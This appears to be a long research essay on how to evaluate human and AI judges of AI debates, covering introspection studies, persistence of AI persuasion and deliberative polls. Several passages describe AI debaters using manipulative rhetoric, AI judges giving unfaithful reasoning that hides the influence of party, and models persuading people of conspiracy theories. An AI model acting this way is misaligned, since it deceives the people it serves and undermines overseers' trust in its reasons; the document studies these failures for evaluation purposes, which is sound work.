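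People also sometimes report influences that had no effect. A power saw running outside the room did not lower students' ratings of a film they were watching, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices mainly by asking what would plausibly have caused them. In support, they found that students' reports of how a passage in a novel had affected them closely matched the guesses of students who hadn't read it.

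These experiments don't show how often people are wrong in general, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected mistakes. They also acknowledged that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. Others may have been right that something else mattered more. A judge who credits the study of 40 cities may be right that the verdict depended on it, but may also have needed a party label they liked to accept the study.

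### Arguing for answers they never gave

In choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly change a person's answer and then ask for the reasons behind it. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) describes the original version, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers sometimes handed them the other photograph, and many then explained why they had chosen it. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), the changed answers were moral opinions. In that study, 69% of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and they often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said.

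Hall, Strandberg and colleagues tried this with politics during a Swedish election campaign (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). Participants rated 12 policies that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, such as raising petrol taxes. For 113 of them, the researchers used sleight of hand to replace about seven answers with ones that favoured the other coalition. When participants explained some of the altered answers, they corrected only 22%. People who described themselves as politically engaged or certain were no better at noticing the changes. Of the 113 participants, 92% accepted an overall score that placed them in the opposing camp.

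*Depolarizing American voters* extended the method to the United States and found Democrats and Republicans equally susceptible to false feedback about their answers.

Accepting a changed answer did not always change how a person intended to vote. In Sweden, participants' voting intentions shifted noticeably toward the coalition that the false answers favoured. About half of those who resisted cited their ideology or how they had voted before. When Rieznik and colleagues repeated the experiment in Argentina, the 56 people tested in person missed 60% of the reversals, but nobody with a preferred candidate switched. Several said strong feelings kept them from voting for the other side. In an online version completed by more than 3,000 people, participants accepted 55% of the reversed answers, again with no significant effect on voting intentions.

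A judge's fluent, argument-based reason is poor evidence that the argument produced the verdict. Someone who can defend an answer they never gave can presumably also defend a verdict that came from party loyalty. But the experiments don't show how often people misreport the causes of real decisions, because participants explained answers they hadn't chosen. The online version also moved each answer only slightly past the midpoint, so some participants may have noticed the change and not minded.

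The Argentine participants were less confident in reversed answers than in unchanged ones, even when they accepted the reversed ones. Confidence ratings can therefore provide information missing from people's explanations, which is another reason to collect confidence ratings with every verdict.

### Whether debate judges notice manipulation

Liu and colleagues asked judges in AI debates, after each verdict, whether either side had used biased reasoning or rhetoric. Judges reported some bias in 55% of the debates in which one side used manipulative rhetoric, and in 49% of those in which neither did. Only 30% correctly identified the manipulative side, and 11% also identified its technique.

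Judges who identified the manipulative side chose it less often than other judges did (48% against 63%). Noticing the rhetoric may have protected them, but they identified the side after giving their verdict, so some may have rejected it for other reasons and then called it biased. Judges who said they were already familiar with the technique were just as likely as other judges to choose the side that used it.

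The judges' explanations were not much help. Judges who cited physical evidence sided with the manipulative debater 69% of the time, and those who cited a suspect's opportunity to commit the crime did so 67% of the time, compared with 62% across all explanations. One judge found a side more persuasive because it pointed out that a colonel's baggy suit had pockets large enough to hide the necklace. That side was also wordier by design, but the judge did not mention its length. Only judges who based their verdict on an inconsistency seemed to resist the manipulative debater. They sided with it in two of eight cases, which is too small a sample to rely on.

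The questionnaire also asked how much biased reasoning had affected the verdict, but Liu and colleagues don't report the answers. Researchers could compare such answers with the measured effect of the manipulation. In a political debate, they could ask judges whether a party label had mattered and check whether those who said no were less affected by it. Cohen's students wrongly thought their party's position was a minor influence, which suggests that many of these judges would not be less affected.

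### When people report their reasons accurately

The main challenge to this pessimism comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that varied in nine features, such as size or plot quality, and then reported how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers estimated the true weights from the choices and compared them with the reported weights. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films.

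Many participants had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the correlations only slightly. Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all of their choices. That suggests they had some direct knowledge of how they decided and weren't just inferring it from their own behaviour.

These results fit better with the older ones than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report accurately when the real influence is easy to notice and a plausible cause of the choice. The size of a home is both, while the position of a pair of stockings is not an obvious reason to prefer it. Party loyalty falls in between. It is a familiar influence on political opinions, but many people think it shouldn't decide whether a study is sound, and they may be reluctant to admit its influence even to themselves, whereas they have no similar reason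 to hide a preference for large kitchens.

Researchers could adapt the method to debate by having each judge decide dozens of short debates in which the size of a study, the party of its source and the length of each speech varied at random. The judges would then say how much each feature had affected their decisions. If they were accurate about study size but consistently understated the effect of party, the problem would be specific to politics rather than a general lack of self-knowledge.

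*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that the stocking experiment tests the wrong thing. It tests whether people know what caused their decision, whereas introspection concerns the process of deciding. This may succeed as a defense of introspection, but it doesn't make judges' reasons more useful here, because the question is whether political identity caused their verdicts.

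### Written reasoning from AI judges

AI judges can explain every verdict with almost no extra work. Their reasoning is called faithful if it includes what actually caused the verdict. Rahman and colleagues list unfaithful reasoning among the known failings of AI models.

Judges' instructions often determine what their stated reasoning looks like. Rahman and colleagues told their AI judges to compare the evidence, assess the sources and note unsupported claims before deciding. Reasoning that follows these steps will look argument-based, whatever produced the verdict. Liu and colleagues limited the AI models that screened their debates to one sentence of at most 25 words, which leaves little room to mention a second influence.

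In Wu's experiment with AI jurors, some jurors cited their persona's background in their reasons. One wrote, "As a father and small-business owner I trust the defendant". Another, whose ideology was opposed to the defendant's background, criticised the defendant both for claiming self-defence without evidence and for dwelling on his privileged status. Wu gives examples like these but doesn't measure how often a juror's politics influenced the verdict without appearing in the stated reasons. A model without a persona may be less likely to mention politics, because nobody has assigned it political views.

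Wu also had the models check that each verdict was consistent with its stated reasons, and generate a new decision if it wasn't. This removes careless errors, but it can't ensure that the stated reasons are the ones that led to the verdict. For example, "The lot has no gate, so it is a public place" is consistent with finding that the volunteer broke the law, even if the judge would have ignored the missing gate had the office belonged to the other party.

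Mirrored questions make it possible to measure how often a judge's stated reasons omit the influence of party. Suppose an AI judge decides 200 pairs like the parking lot case and reaches different verdicts on the Republican and Democratic versions in 30 of them. When it judges the same version twice, its verdicts differ in 12 of 200 cases, so party accounts for roughly 18 of the 30 differences. If the judge gives party as a reason in only 3 of the 30 pairs, it has left party out in at least 15 of those 18, or 83%.

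Researchers can also test the reasons the judge does give. If the judge called the missing gate decisive, they can add a gate to the transcript and run the debate again. Getting the same verdict would cast doubt on the explanation. If the verdict changes, the gate mattered, but the party may have mattered too.

### What stated reasons are good for

A low count of group-based reasons is weak evidence that political identity didn't affect the verdicts. In the parking lot example, about one verdict in eight depended on the volunteer's party. If only 2% of judges gave a group-based reason, the coding would miss most of the effect. A judge's admission of following a party is more informative because it is unflattering, but it could still be mistaken, like the complaints about the power saw.

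Judges' stated reasons are more useful for finding faults in an experiment. If several judges write that the campaign office's parking lot belongs to the city, they have misread the case, and the researchers should state more clearly who owns it. If mainly Republicans write that a Democratic volunteer was probably looking for trouble, the swap has changed what judges assume about the facts as well as who benefits.

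The judges' stated reasons can also suggest hypotheses. Suppose many Republicans who reject the ordinance write that police could never enforce it. This might be their real objection, or just a more respectable reason to give than party loyalty. Researchers could add to half of the transcripts a passage showing that police in similar cities enforced their bans easily. If Republican support rises, enforcement was a real concern for at least some of them. If support stays the same and the next group of judges gives a different objection, the stated reason probably didn't decide their verdicts.

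## Judging again after a delay

Judges often can't say accurately why they reached a verdict, but researchers can ask them for the verdict again later. If a slogan or a party label stirred up group feeling, that feeling should wear off within days, but a good reason should still seem good after a month. On this view, judges who give the same verdict again are more likely than those who change it to have first given the verdict they would reach on reflection.

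The elaboration likelihood model, a standard theory of persuasion, gives this idea some support. Its main claim, as Sheen (2025) describes it in *Durable attitude change using active processing*, is that people who think hard about a message's arguments form lasting attitudes that resist later counterarguments. In this model, superficial cues, such as an attractive speaker or an emotional appeal, change people's minds quickly but not for long.

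A party label can influence a judge for longer than an attractive speaker can, even though both seem like superficial cues. The speaker stops mattering soon after the message ends, but the judge still belongs to the party the next day and still has friends and news sources that share its views.

### Who judges, and when

Suppose two AI systems debate the earlier question of whether the city should pay for gun lockers at public buildings. The transcript mentions that the Democrats on the council support the lockers. Researchers assign people at random to three groups:

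| Group | Reads the debate | Gives a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat judges | Yes | At once, after a week and after a month |
| Late judges | Yes, on the same day as the repeat judges | Only after a month |
| Comparison group | No | At the same three times as the repeat judges |

The comparison group shows what would have happened without the debate. If someone fires a gun in the city library during the month, support for lockers may rise even among people who never read the transcript. Without this group, researchers would mistake that rise for a lasting effect of the debate.

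Comparing the repeat judges with the late judges helps to measure loyalty to an earlier answer. A repeat judge who chose the lockers a month ago may choose them again only to be consistent. If 55% of the repeat judges support the lockers after a month but only 53% of the late judges do, giving an earlier verdict accounts for about 2 points. Loyalty may explain only part of that difference, since giving a verdict can also make people think harder about the debate and remember more of it.

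Researchers should collect confidence ratings each time, as in the earlier tests. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 people in which GPT-4 tried either to strengthen or to weaken their views on subjects such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident for up to 21 days, but never more confident.

Some judges will not return for the second round, and they may differ from those who do. Republicans who found the debate irritating might ignore the second invitation, which would make the debate look more persuasive than it was. A cautious check is to assume that everyone who dropped out went back to their original view, then see whether an effect remains.

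The test only makes sense for human judges, or for AI judges that remember the debate. A model that starts a new session without the transcript has no memory of the debate that could fade, and one that receives the transcript again judges it as if for the first time.

### Measuring persistence

Persistence is the share of the debate's immediate effect that remains later:

persistence = delayed effect / immediate effect

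In this invented result, half of the judges are Democrats and half are Republicans, and the comparison group's support stays at 50% in both parties throughout:

| Judges | No debate | At once | A month later | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 62% | 55% | 42% |
| Democrats | 50% | 66% | 60% | 63% |
| Republicans | 50% | 58% | 50% | 0% |

Across all judges, the effect was 12 points immediately and 5 after the delay, so persistence was 5/12, or 42%. Much more of the effect lasted among Democrats, for whom the lockers were congenial, than among Republicans.

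Political identity could explain this. The arguments may have persuaded some Republicans, who then gradually returned to their earlier view as they talked to friends who disliked a Democratic proposal. Democrats who reached the same verdict would have met with approval, so they would have had less reason to change it.

Memory could explain the result equally well. Democrats may have read the case for the lockers more attentively because they liked its conclusion, and so remembered more of it. Republicans may have returned to 50% because they forgot the arguments, even if no one in their party had mentioned lockers.

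The percentages also exaggerate the contrast. Democrats lost 6 points over the month and Republicans lost 8. Persistence differs so much mainly because the initial effect was twice as large for Democrats. The gap between the parties was 8 points at first and 10 points a month later. If a brief surge of party feeling had caused the original gap, the gap should have shrunk as the feeling passed.

Persistence is also hard to measure precisely. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for a delayed effect of 5 points runs from about 0.6 to 9.4 points. Even if researchers knew that the immediate effect was exactly 12 points, persistence could be anywhere from 5% to 78%. The problem is worse for an evenly matched debate, which may hardly change average support, because dividing by an immediate effect close to zero gives a meaningless answer.

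Research on fact-checks during the 2020 US election shows that these figures can be wrong. The original article said that 66% of the fact-checks' effect on beliefs remained after a week and 50% after more than two weeks. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* lowers these to 48.9% and 34.3%, and the second figure could be zero. One cause was a copying mistake that made the code analyse answers from the wrong survey. Persistence also varied widely between fact-checks. Of the six that researchers followed for more than two weeks, one about a remark attributed to Donald Trump had an effect that barely faded, while the other five no longer had a detectable effect.

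### How long AI persuasion lasts

There appears to be no published experiment in which people judged the same AI debate twice, days or weeks apart. The closest evidence comes from conversations in which one AI model tries to persuade one person, with no opposing debater.

In their UK experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after they had discussed a political issue with GPT-4o. The immediate effect, measured against people who had no persuasive conversation, was roughly 10 percentage points. Between 36% and 42% of that effect, or about 4 points, remained after a month.

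The result may not carry over to debate. In the same experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the model. Sheen argues that the effects of conversation should last because people work through the argument by putting their own view into words and answering objections. A judge who can question the debaters does some of this, but one who only reads a transcript does less, so that judge's verdict might fade faster.

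In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), AI models argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US presidential election. About a third of the effect on people's preference between the candidates remained more than a month later. A reviewer quoted in the article's *Peer Review File* put the initial effect at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, which would leave about 1 point. Another reviewer asked how many participants had dropped out by the follow-up, and whether people willing to keep talking to an AI model were also easier to persuade.

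*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, points out that these conversations changed the preferences of people who opposed the candidate more than those of the candidate's supporters. Many supporters already sat near the top of the scale and had little room to move, so their smaller change does not mean that they resisted the arguments. The conversations did make supporters more likely to say they would vote. A debate experiment would face the same problem if most Democrats or most Republicans already agreed on the question. Participants also knew that the AI model would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), and a debate judge knows this too.

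The most durable effect comes from research on conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. In the first of two main experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more on a 100-point scale than it did among people who discussed something else. Belief did not change significantly between the end of the conversation and follow-ups ten days and two months later. The effect was still 12.7 points when the researchers assumed that the 14% who skipped follow-up had returned to their original beliefs.

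These figures come from the original article, whose data have since been corrected. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, published in *Science* in 2026, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, covering 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, and still report that the effect remained after two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, whose group reproduced the results in two experiments of its own.

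It is not clear why this effect lasted when the others mostly faded. GPT-4 Turbo responded to the specific evidence each person gave, which may have left them fewer reasons to return to their earlier belief. Voters, by contrast, hear many opposing messages during a presidential campaign. The kind of belief may also matter, because someone who learns that a piece of evidence is false can't easily keep using it, whereas a preference between candidates depends on many things at once.

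If good reasons last and feelings fade, conversations built on emotion should have less persistent effects than those built on facts. One comparison suggests otherwise. Deep canvassing is a long, emotionally engaging conversation that encourages people to see things from someone else's perspective. *Deep canvassing using AI* reports that when an AI model held such conversations about immigration with US adults, 30% to 40% of the effect remained after five weeks, in the middle of an election campaign. That is about the same as in the UK experiments, where the models were most persuasive when they concentrated on facts:

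| Source | Subject | Delay | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | UK political issues | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | US presidential candidates | More than a month | About a third |
| *Deep canvassing using AI* | Immigration | Five weeks | 30% to 40% |
| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy theories | Two months | Nearly all |

The comparison is loose because the experiments differ in country, subject and measure, and because taking another person's perspective is different from siding with a party. But the similar figures make it harder to argue that a persistence of, for example, 40% indicates one kind of persuasion rather than another.

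Debates may also produce a different pattern from any of these conversations. A judge who has heard the best objections to the lockers may be less swayed when they come up again at work, so the verdict could last longer. Or the judge may forget both sides' arguments and return to an earlier belief.

### Party messages after a week

Sheen followed people longer than the other researchers did, and also tested messages about political parties. In the first of two experiments, 632 Americans either discussed legal kidney markets with GPT-3.5, which argued in favour, or wrote down their own opinion. They rated their support from 1 to 9 before and after the task, and again one, seven and eighteen weeks later.

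After eighteen weeks, people who had talked to the chatbot averaged 4.27, a statistically significant rise from their own starting average of 3.95. But their change was no longer significantly different from that of people who had written down their opinion, either at seven weeks (p = 0.20) or at eighteen (p = 0.15), when only 350 of the 632 participants were left. The effect may well have lasted, since the estimate was still positive, but the experiment was too small to show it.

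The chatbot used four styles of argument, and Sheen reports that only storytelling still had an effect at seven weeks. This is weak evidence that the effect of storytelling lasts longer. Storytelling narrowly passed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.045), arguments about overall benefit narrowly missed it (p = 0.08), and a direct test found no significant difference between the styles.

The second experiment tested appeals to political identity. GPT-4o argued for either kidney markets or free trade to 867 Democrats and Republicans, telling some why their own party favoured the policy and others why the opposing party was against it. Both messages raised support immediately, with no significant difference between them, although Sheen had expected the message about the opposing party to work better. A week later, support among people who heard either message was still higher than before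 they heard it, but the combined effect was no longer significant compared with people who had only written down their opinion (p = 0.10).

This experiment can't show whether party cues fade faster than arguments, because both of its messages appealed to party. Sheen would have needed a third message that made the same case without mentioning a party. The delay was also short, at one week, and followed a single conversation of a few minutes.

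Sheen also tested people's memories after the week. Those who said they remembered the conversation vividly had changed their minds slightly more (a correlation of 0.12), but those who could accurately recall an argument from it had not (−0.01). The recall result is weak evidence against the idea that opinions fade because people forget the arguments. People may keep a conclusion long after forgetting the reasons for it. The vividness result is hard to interpret, because changing your mind may itself make a conversation more memorable.

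### Why fading and lasting are both ambiguous

A judge may abandon a verdict after a delay even when the original reasons for it were excellent. Suppose the case for the lockers rests on a calculation that they would cost less than the guards who now search visitors. A judge may follow the calculation, find it convincing, and be unable to reconstruct it a month later. The first verdict would then be closer to the reflective one, because the judge still understood the argument when giving it. A judge may also change a verdict after learning something new and relevant, which is a proper result of reflection.

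Lasting verdicts are no easier to interpret, because party loyalty also lasts. A judge who sided with the lockers because Democrats support them will probably still be a Democrat in a month, and may by then have heard other Democrats praise the idea. That verdict could outlast one based on a subtle argument. The delay test is better at detecting brief reactions, such as anger at an insult in the transcript, than at detecting settled loyalty.

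A persuasive false argument can also have a lasting effect. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed AI models to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that people were unsure about. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people trusted the model more when it had argued for the conspiracy. Telling a model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, and a later correction reversed the effect. Without a correction, a judge may keep believing a persuasive falsehood for reasons unrelated to party.

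Sometimes a message becomes more persuasive with time, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. It can happen when people hear a convincing message from a source they distrust, then forget the source sooner than the message. Suppose a progressive think tank's study supports the case for the lockers. Republicans discount it at first, and their support rises only from 50% to 52%. A month later, many remember the study but not who carried it out, and their support reaches 55%. Persistence would be 5/2, or 250%.

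Forgetting a source's name improves the verdict only if the judges had no good reason to distrust the source. The same is true of removing the name from the transcript.

### Showing the transcript again

To separate forgetting from a change of mind, researchers can ask judges for a second verdict after a month, with half answering from memory and half rereading the transcript first. In the example, 58% of Republicans originally supported the lockers, and 50% do when they answer from memory a month later. If 57% do after rereading, most of the decline came from forgetting. If only 51% do, forgetting explains little of the decline, and fewer of them find the same arguments convincing than a month earlier.

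If judges change their verdicts after a delay, the cause could be their party's influence or a sound objection they have since heard. Researchers can ask what judges have read or discussed about the topic. They should also show the transcript to people who have never seen it. If it persuades them as well as it did the first readers, news events probably did not cause the change.

Judges who reread the debate see the party label again along with the arguments, which could revive whatever feeling the label caused the first time. Some judges should therefore reread a version without the label. If support returns only among judges who see the label again, being reminded of the arguments was not enough to restore it.

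Another way to keep people from defending an earlier answer is to ask them a new but related question. After the attempt to assassinate Trump in 2024, some Democrats believed it was faked and some Republicans believed it was an inside job. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment in which an AI model discussed these beliefs with the people who held them. Two months later, after a second attempt, the people who had discussed their beliefs with the model were half as likely as other participants to believe conspiracy theories about the new event. They had no earlier answer about it to defend, so the conversation seems to have changed how they thought about such claims. Similarly, a month after the locker debate, its judges could decide whether the city should install metal detectors, without being told the parties' positions.

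The most direct test of the premise is to vary the party label and the evidence separately and see which effect fades faster. Half of the transcripts would say that Democrats support the lockers and half that Republicans do. Within each half, some would cite a weak study and some a strong one. Suppose judges are 8 points more likely to support the lockers when their own party does, and 10 points more likely when the study is strong. If these effects fall to 2 and 5 points after a month, 25% of the label's effect remains and 50% of the evidence's, as the premise predicts. If they fall to 6 and 3 points, 75% of the label's effect remains and only 30% of the evidence's, so waiting a month would make verdicts depend more on party relative to evidence.

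By the earlier formula, detecting a fall from 8 points to 2 takes about 2,100 verdicts in each of four cells if different people judge at each time. Fewer verdicts are needed if the same people judge twice, but sticking to their first verdict could make the effects of both the label and the evidence seem to last longer than they do.

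## Comparing quick verdicts with extended deliberation

Judges who wait a month have more time, but no better information and no one from the other party to talk to. In a more demanding test that adds both, researchers bring Democrats and Republicans together for several days, give them briefing papers and access to experts, and have them discuss the question. The researchers then check how often judges who only read a short AI debate reach the same verdict as this panel.

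For the ordinance, 500 residents might spend a weekend on the city's gun policy while another 500 each read the AI debate and decide within minutes. Suppose 58% of the quick judges and 60% of the panel support the ordinance. The totals nearly match, but they could hide a large difference within the parties:

| Residents | Quick verdict | Deliberative verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 65% |
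| Republicans | 41% | 55% |

The gap between the parties is 34 points among the quick judges and 10 points on the panel. Researchers should therefore compare verdicts within each party and over many questions, since a match on one question could easily be luck.

### How a deliberative poll works

The best-developed panel of this kind is the deliberative poll. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe how it works:

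1. An advisory committee of people with opposing views checks briefing papers that give the arguments for and against each proposal.
2. Researchers survey a random sample of the public before anyone sees the papers.
3. The participants meet in one place, usually for a long weekend. Researchers assign them at random to small groups, each with a moderator trained not to reveal an opinion.
4. Each group discusses the proposals and agrees on questions for experts who disagree with one another.
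5. Participants answer the original survey again, in private.
6. Where possible, a control group answers both surveys without receiving the papers or joining the discussions.

The groups don't vote or try to reach a consensus, unlike citizens' juries, which try to agree on a recommendation. This reduces the pressure to go along with the group and lets researchers see how each person's opinion changed.

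### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States gathered in Dallas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room. They discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Each participant stayed in the same group of about 13 people, alternating between 90-minute discussions and sessions with experts. A control group of 844 voters answered the same questions at about the same times.

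Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On each of these, most Democrats and most Republicans took opposite sides, and at least 15% of each party chose the most extreme rating. The table gives average ratings for six of them, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour), before and after the weekend:

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.9 → 5.3 |
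| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded savings bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 |

Each party moved away from some of its own positions. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for the savings bonds fell from 62% to 21%. The gap between the parties narrowed significantly more than in the control group on 20 of the 26 proposals, including the trade agreement, which both parties ended up favouring. On a few, such as the Green New Deal, the gap grew slightly.

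Participants who began at 0 or 10 also moved toward the middle on all 26 proposals. They could move only in that direction, so some of this would have happened without any discussion. But they moved significantly further than people in the control group who started at the same extremes.

The weekend also made participants feel warmer toward the other party. On a "feeling thermometer", Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. Ratings of their own party changed by less than 3 points, so participants seem to have reconsidered policies without becoming less attached to their party.

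These changes are large, but their cause is unclear. People who will spend a weekend discussing politics with strangers may be more open to changing their minds than people who only answer surveys. The briefing papers also didn't say which candidates or parties supported each proposal, so the lack of identity cues may have caused some of the change. Fishkin and colleagues note that when earlier polls tested the components separately, people who received only information hardly changed their opinions. That suggests the discussion mattered, though it might have worked by exposing people to good arguments or by making them want to agree with people they had come to like.

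### What remained a year later

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again during the 2020 presidential campaign. They combined each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a single score from liberal to conservative. After ten months, participants' scores had moved a long way back toward their starting point, and the remaining effect seemed to disappear when participants were compared with the control group.

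A year after the weekend, the two groups' voting intentions still differed. Participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues think deliberation made people more politically engaged, and that this affected how they voted. Such a strong influence on votes is surprising, because most of the weekend's effect on policy opinions had faded.

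If opinions change during the weekend and then change back, researchers must decide which opinions to use as the standard. Fishkin and colleagues favour those people hold at the end of the weekend, when the arguments are fresh. Afterwards people forget the arguments and return to their usual friends and news sources. This is a good reason to use the end-of-weekend opinions, but a temporary wish to fit in with the group would produce the same pattern. Asking participants to reread the briefing papers after ten months, as in the delay test, would help separate the two explanations.

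### Scoring against an imperfect standard

Even a well-run panel will sometimes miss the reflective verdict, so how often quick verdicts match the panel's verdict is not the same as how often they match the reflective verdict. Researchers can estimate the second rate by convening two panels and measuring how often the panels agree.

Suppose two panels each decide the same 100 questions by majority, and agree on 80. The majority of the quick judges matches a panel on 72. Let *a* be the share of questions on which a panel reaches the reflective verdict. With only two possible answers, the panels agree when both reach it or both miss it:

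a² + (1 − a)² = 0.80, so a ≈ 0.89

The equation has a second solution, 0.11, but that would mean the panels were nearly always wrong. Now let *q* be the share of questions on which the quick verdict is the reflective one. It matches the panel's verdict when both are right or both are wrong:

q × 0.89 + (1 − q) × 0.11 = 0.72, so q ≈ 0.78

On these figures, a panel reaches the reflective verdict 89% of the time, compared with 78% for the quick judges. The raw match rate of 72% understates the quick judges' accuracy because some mismatches are the panel's mistakes.

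The calculation assumes that each question has one reflective verdict, that the two panels are equally good, and that errors are independent, so a mistake by one panel doesn't make the other panel or the quick judges more likely to make one. Errors aren't independent when the panels and judges share a political identity. In a city where 70% of residents are Democrats, two random panels will both be mostly Democratic, and so will the quick judges. Party loyalty may lead all of them to the same wrong answer, and the calculation would count their agreement as evidence that they are right.

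Suppose this happens on 10 of the 100 questions. On the other 90, the panels agree 70 times and the quick verdict matches a panel 62 times. Repeating the calculation for those 90, and counting the other 10 as errors, gives:

| | If all errors are independent | If 10 questions produce a shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Panel reaches the reflective verdict | 89% | 79% |
| Quick verdict is the reflective one | 78% | 68% |

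The observed agreement is the same in both columns, so researchers can't use it to tell which column is correct. They can look for shared errors by convening one panel with a Democratic majority and another with a Republican majority. If these panels agree much less often than two panels with the same majority, party is probably affecting their verdicts. Different people should write each panel's briefing papers, since one misleading paper could lead both panels to the same mistake.

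The number of questions also limits how precisely agreement between panels can be estimated. America in One Room covered 47 proposals in a weekend. If two panels agreed on about 80% of 47 questions, the 95% confidence interval for their agreement rate would run from roughly 69% to 91%. Even if every error were independent, a panel's rate of reaching the reflective verdict could then be anywhere from 81% to 95%.

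### When discussion makes groups more extreme

Shared errors can also develop during deliberation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leans, which he calls the law of group polarization. Fishkin and colleagues describe the two causes that Sunstein and others identified, building on small-group research.

One explanation is an imbalance in the arguments members bring. Twelve supporters of the ordinance might know ten arguments for it between them and only two against, so each member mostly hears new reasons to support it. The other explanation is social comparison. Members who find that the rest of the group feels more strongly than they do may strengthen their own views to match.

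Only the second cause is clearly about belonging to a group. An unbalanced set of arguments could distort a panel's verdict even if no member is protecting a political identity, unless the members allow for arguments that nobody in the room has thought of.

Fishkin and colleagues reply that a deliberative poll is designed to weaken both causes. The briefing papers and experts supply arguments that a group might lack, moderators take the group through both sides, and random assignment mixes supporters of different parties. Participants never have to reveal their final opinions, so they have less reason to shift them toward the group's.

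America in One Room fits this reply, since the parties usually moved closer together. But every group there had these protections, so the results can't show which ones were necessary. Researchers could test whether mixing the parties was necessary by assigning some participants to single-party groups with the same papers and experts. If those groups became more extreme while the mixed groups did not, balanced information alone would not be enough to prevent polarization.

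### Small panels of debate judges

Convening a weekend panel for every debate used in training would cost far too much. Combining the verdicts of a few judges who have read the same debate is cheaper. Carro and colleagues tested this after their experiment by sorting 216 of their human judges into 72 groups of three, whose members never met.

When each group decided by majority vote, 43.1% of groups were right before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident judges' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Weighting the votes made only two more of the 72 groups correct after the debate, which is weak evidence that weighting helps.

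Most of the rise came from the debate, not from the voting. Single judges had also improved, and majority voting magnifies an improvement that takes judges from below 50% to above it. If three independent judges are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

When individuals are right 45% of the time (p = 0.45), the majority is right 42.5% of the time. At p = 0.60, the majority is right 64.8% of the time, so a 15-point improvement for individuals becomes a 22-point improvement for groups. This is also why juries can amplify errors their members share.

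Discussion did not make the human judges more accurate. In a separate condition, groups of two to four people read a debate, gave their verdicts, and then talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Accuracy was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. These conversations were much shorter than a deliberative poll and had no experts or briefing papers, but they show that a panel's growing confidence is poor evidence that discussion has improved its verdict.

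Carro and colleagues also had AI judges discuss debates in panels of three or seven. They instructed some judges to hold a correct belief about the general topic and others a false one. The table shows how often judges in the minority after the debate gave way during discussion:

| Panel | Minority judges who gave up a correct answer | Minority judges who gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
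| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, correct minorities gave in to the majority more often than incorrect ones. This is a problem for AI debate, which relies on the truth being easier to defend. However, the judges with false beliefs may have followed their instructions more closely.

The pattern reversed in the varied panels, though the contrast with uniform panels was statistically clear only with seven judges. Discussion also raised the accuracy of the varied seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The varied judges differed in both model and persona, so the experiment can't show which difference helped.

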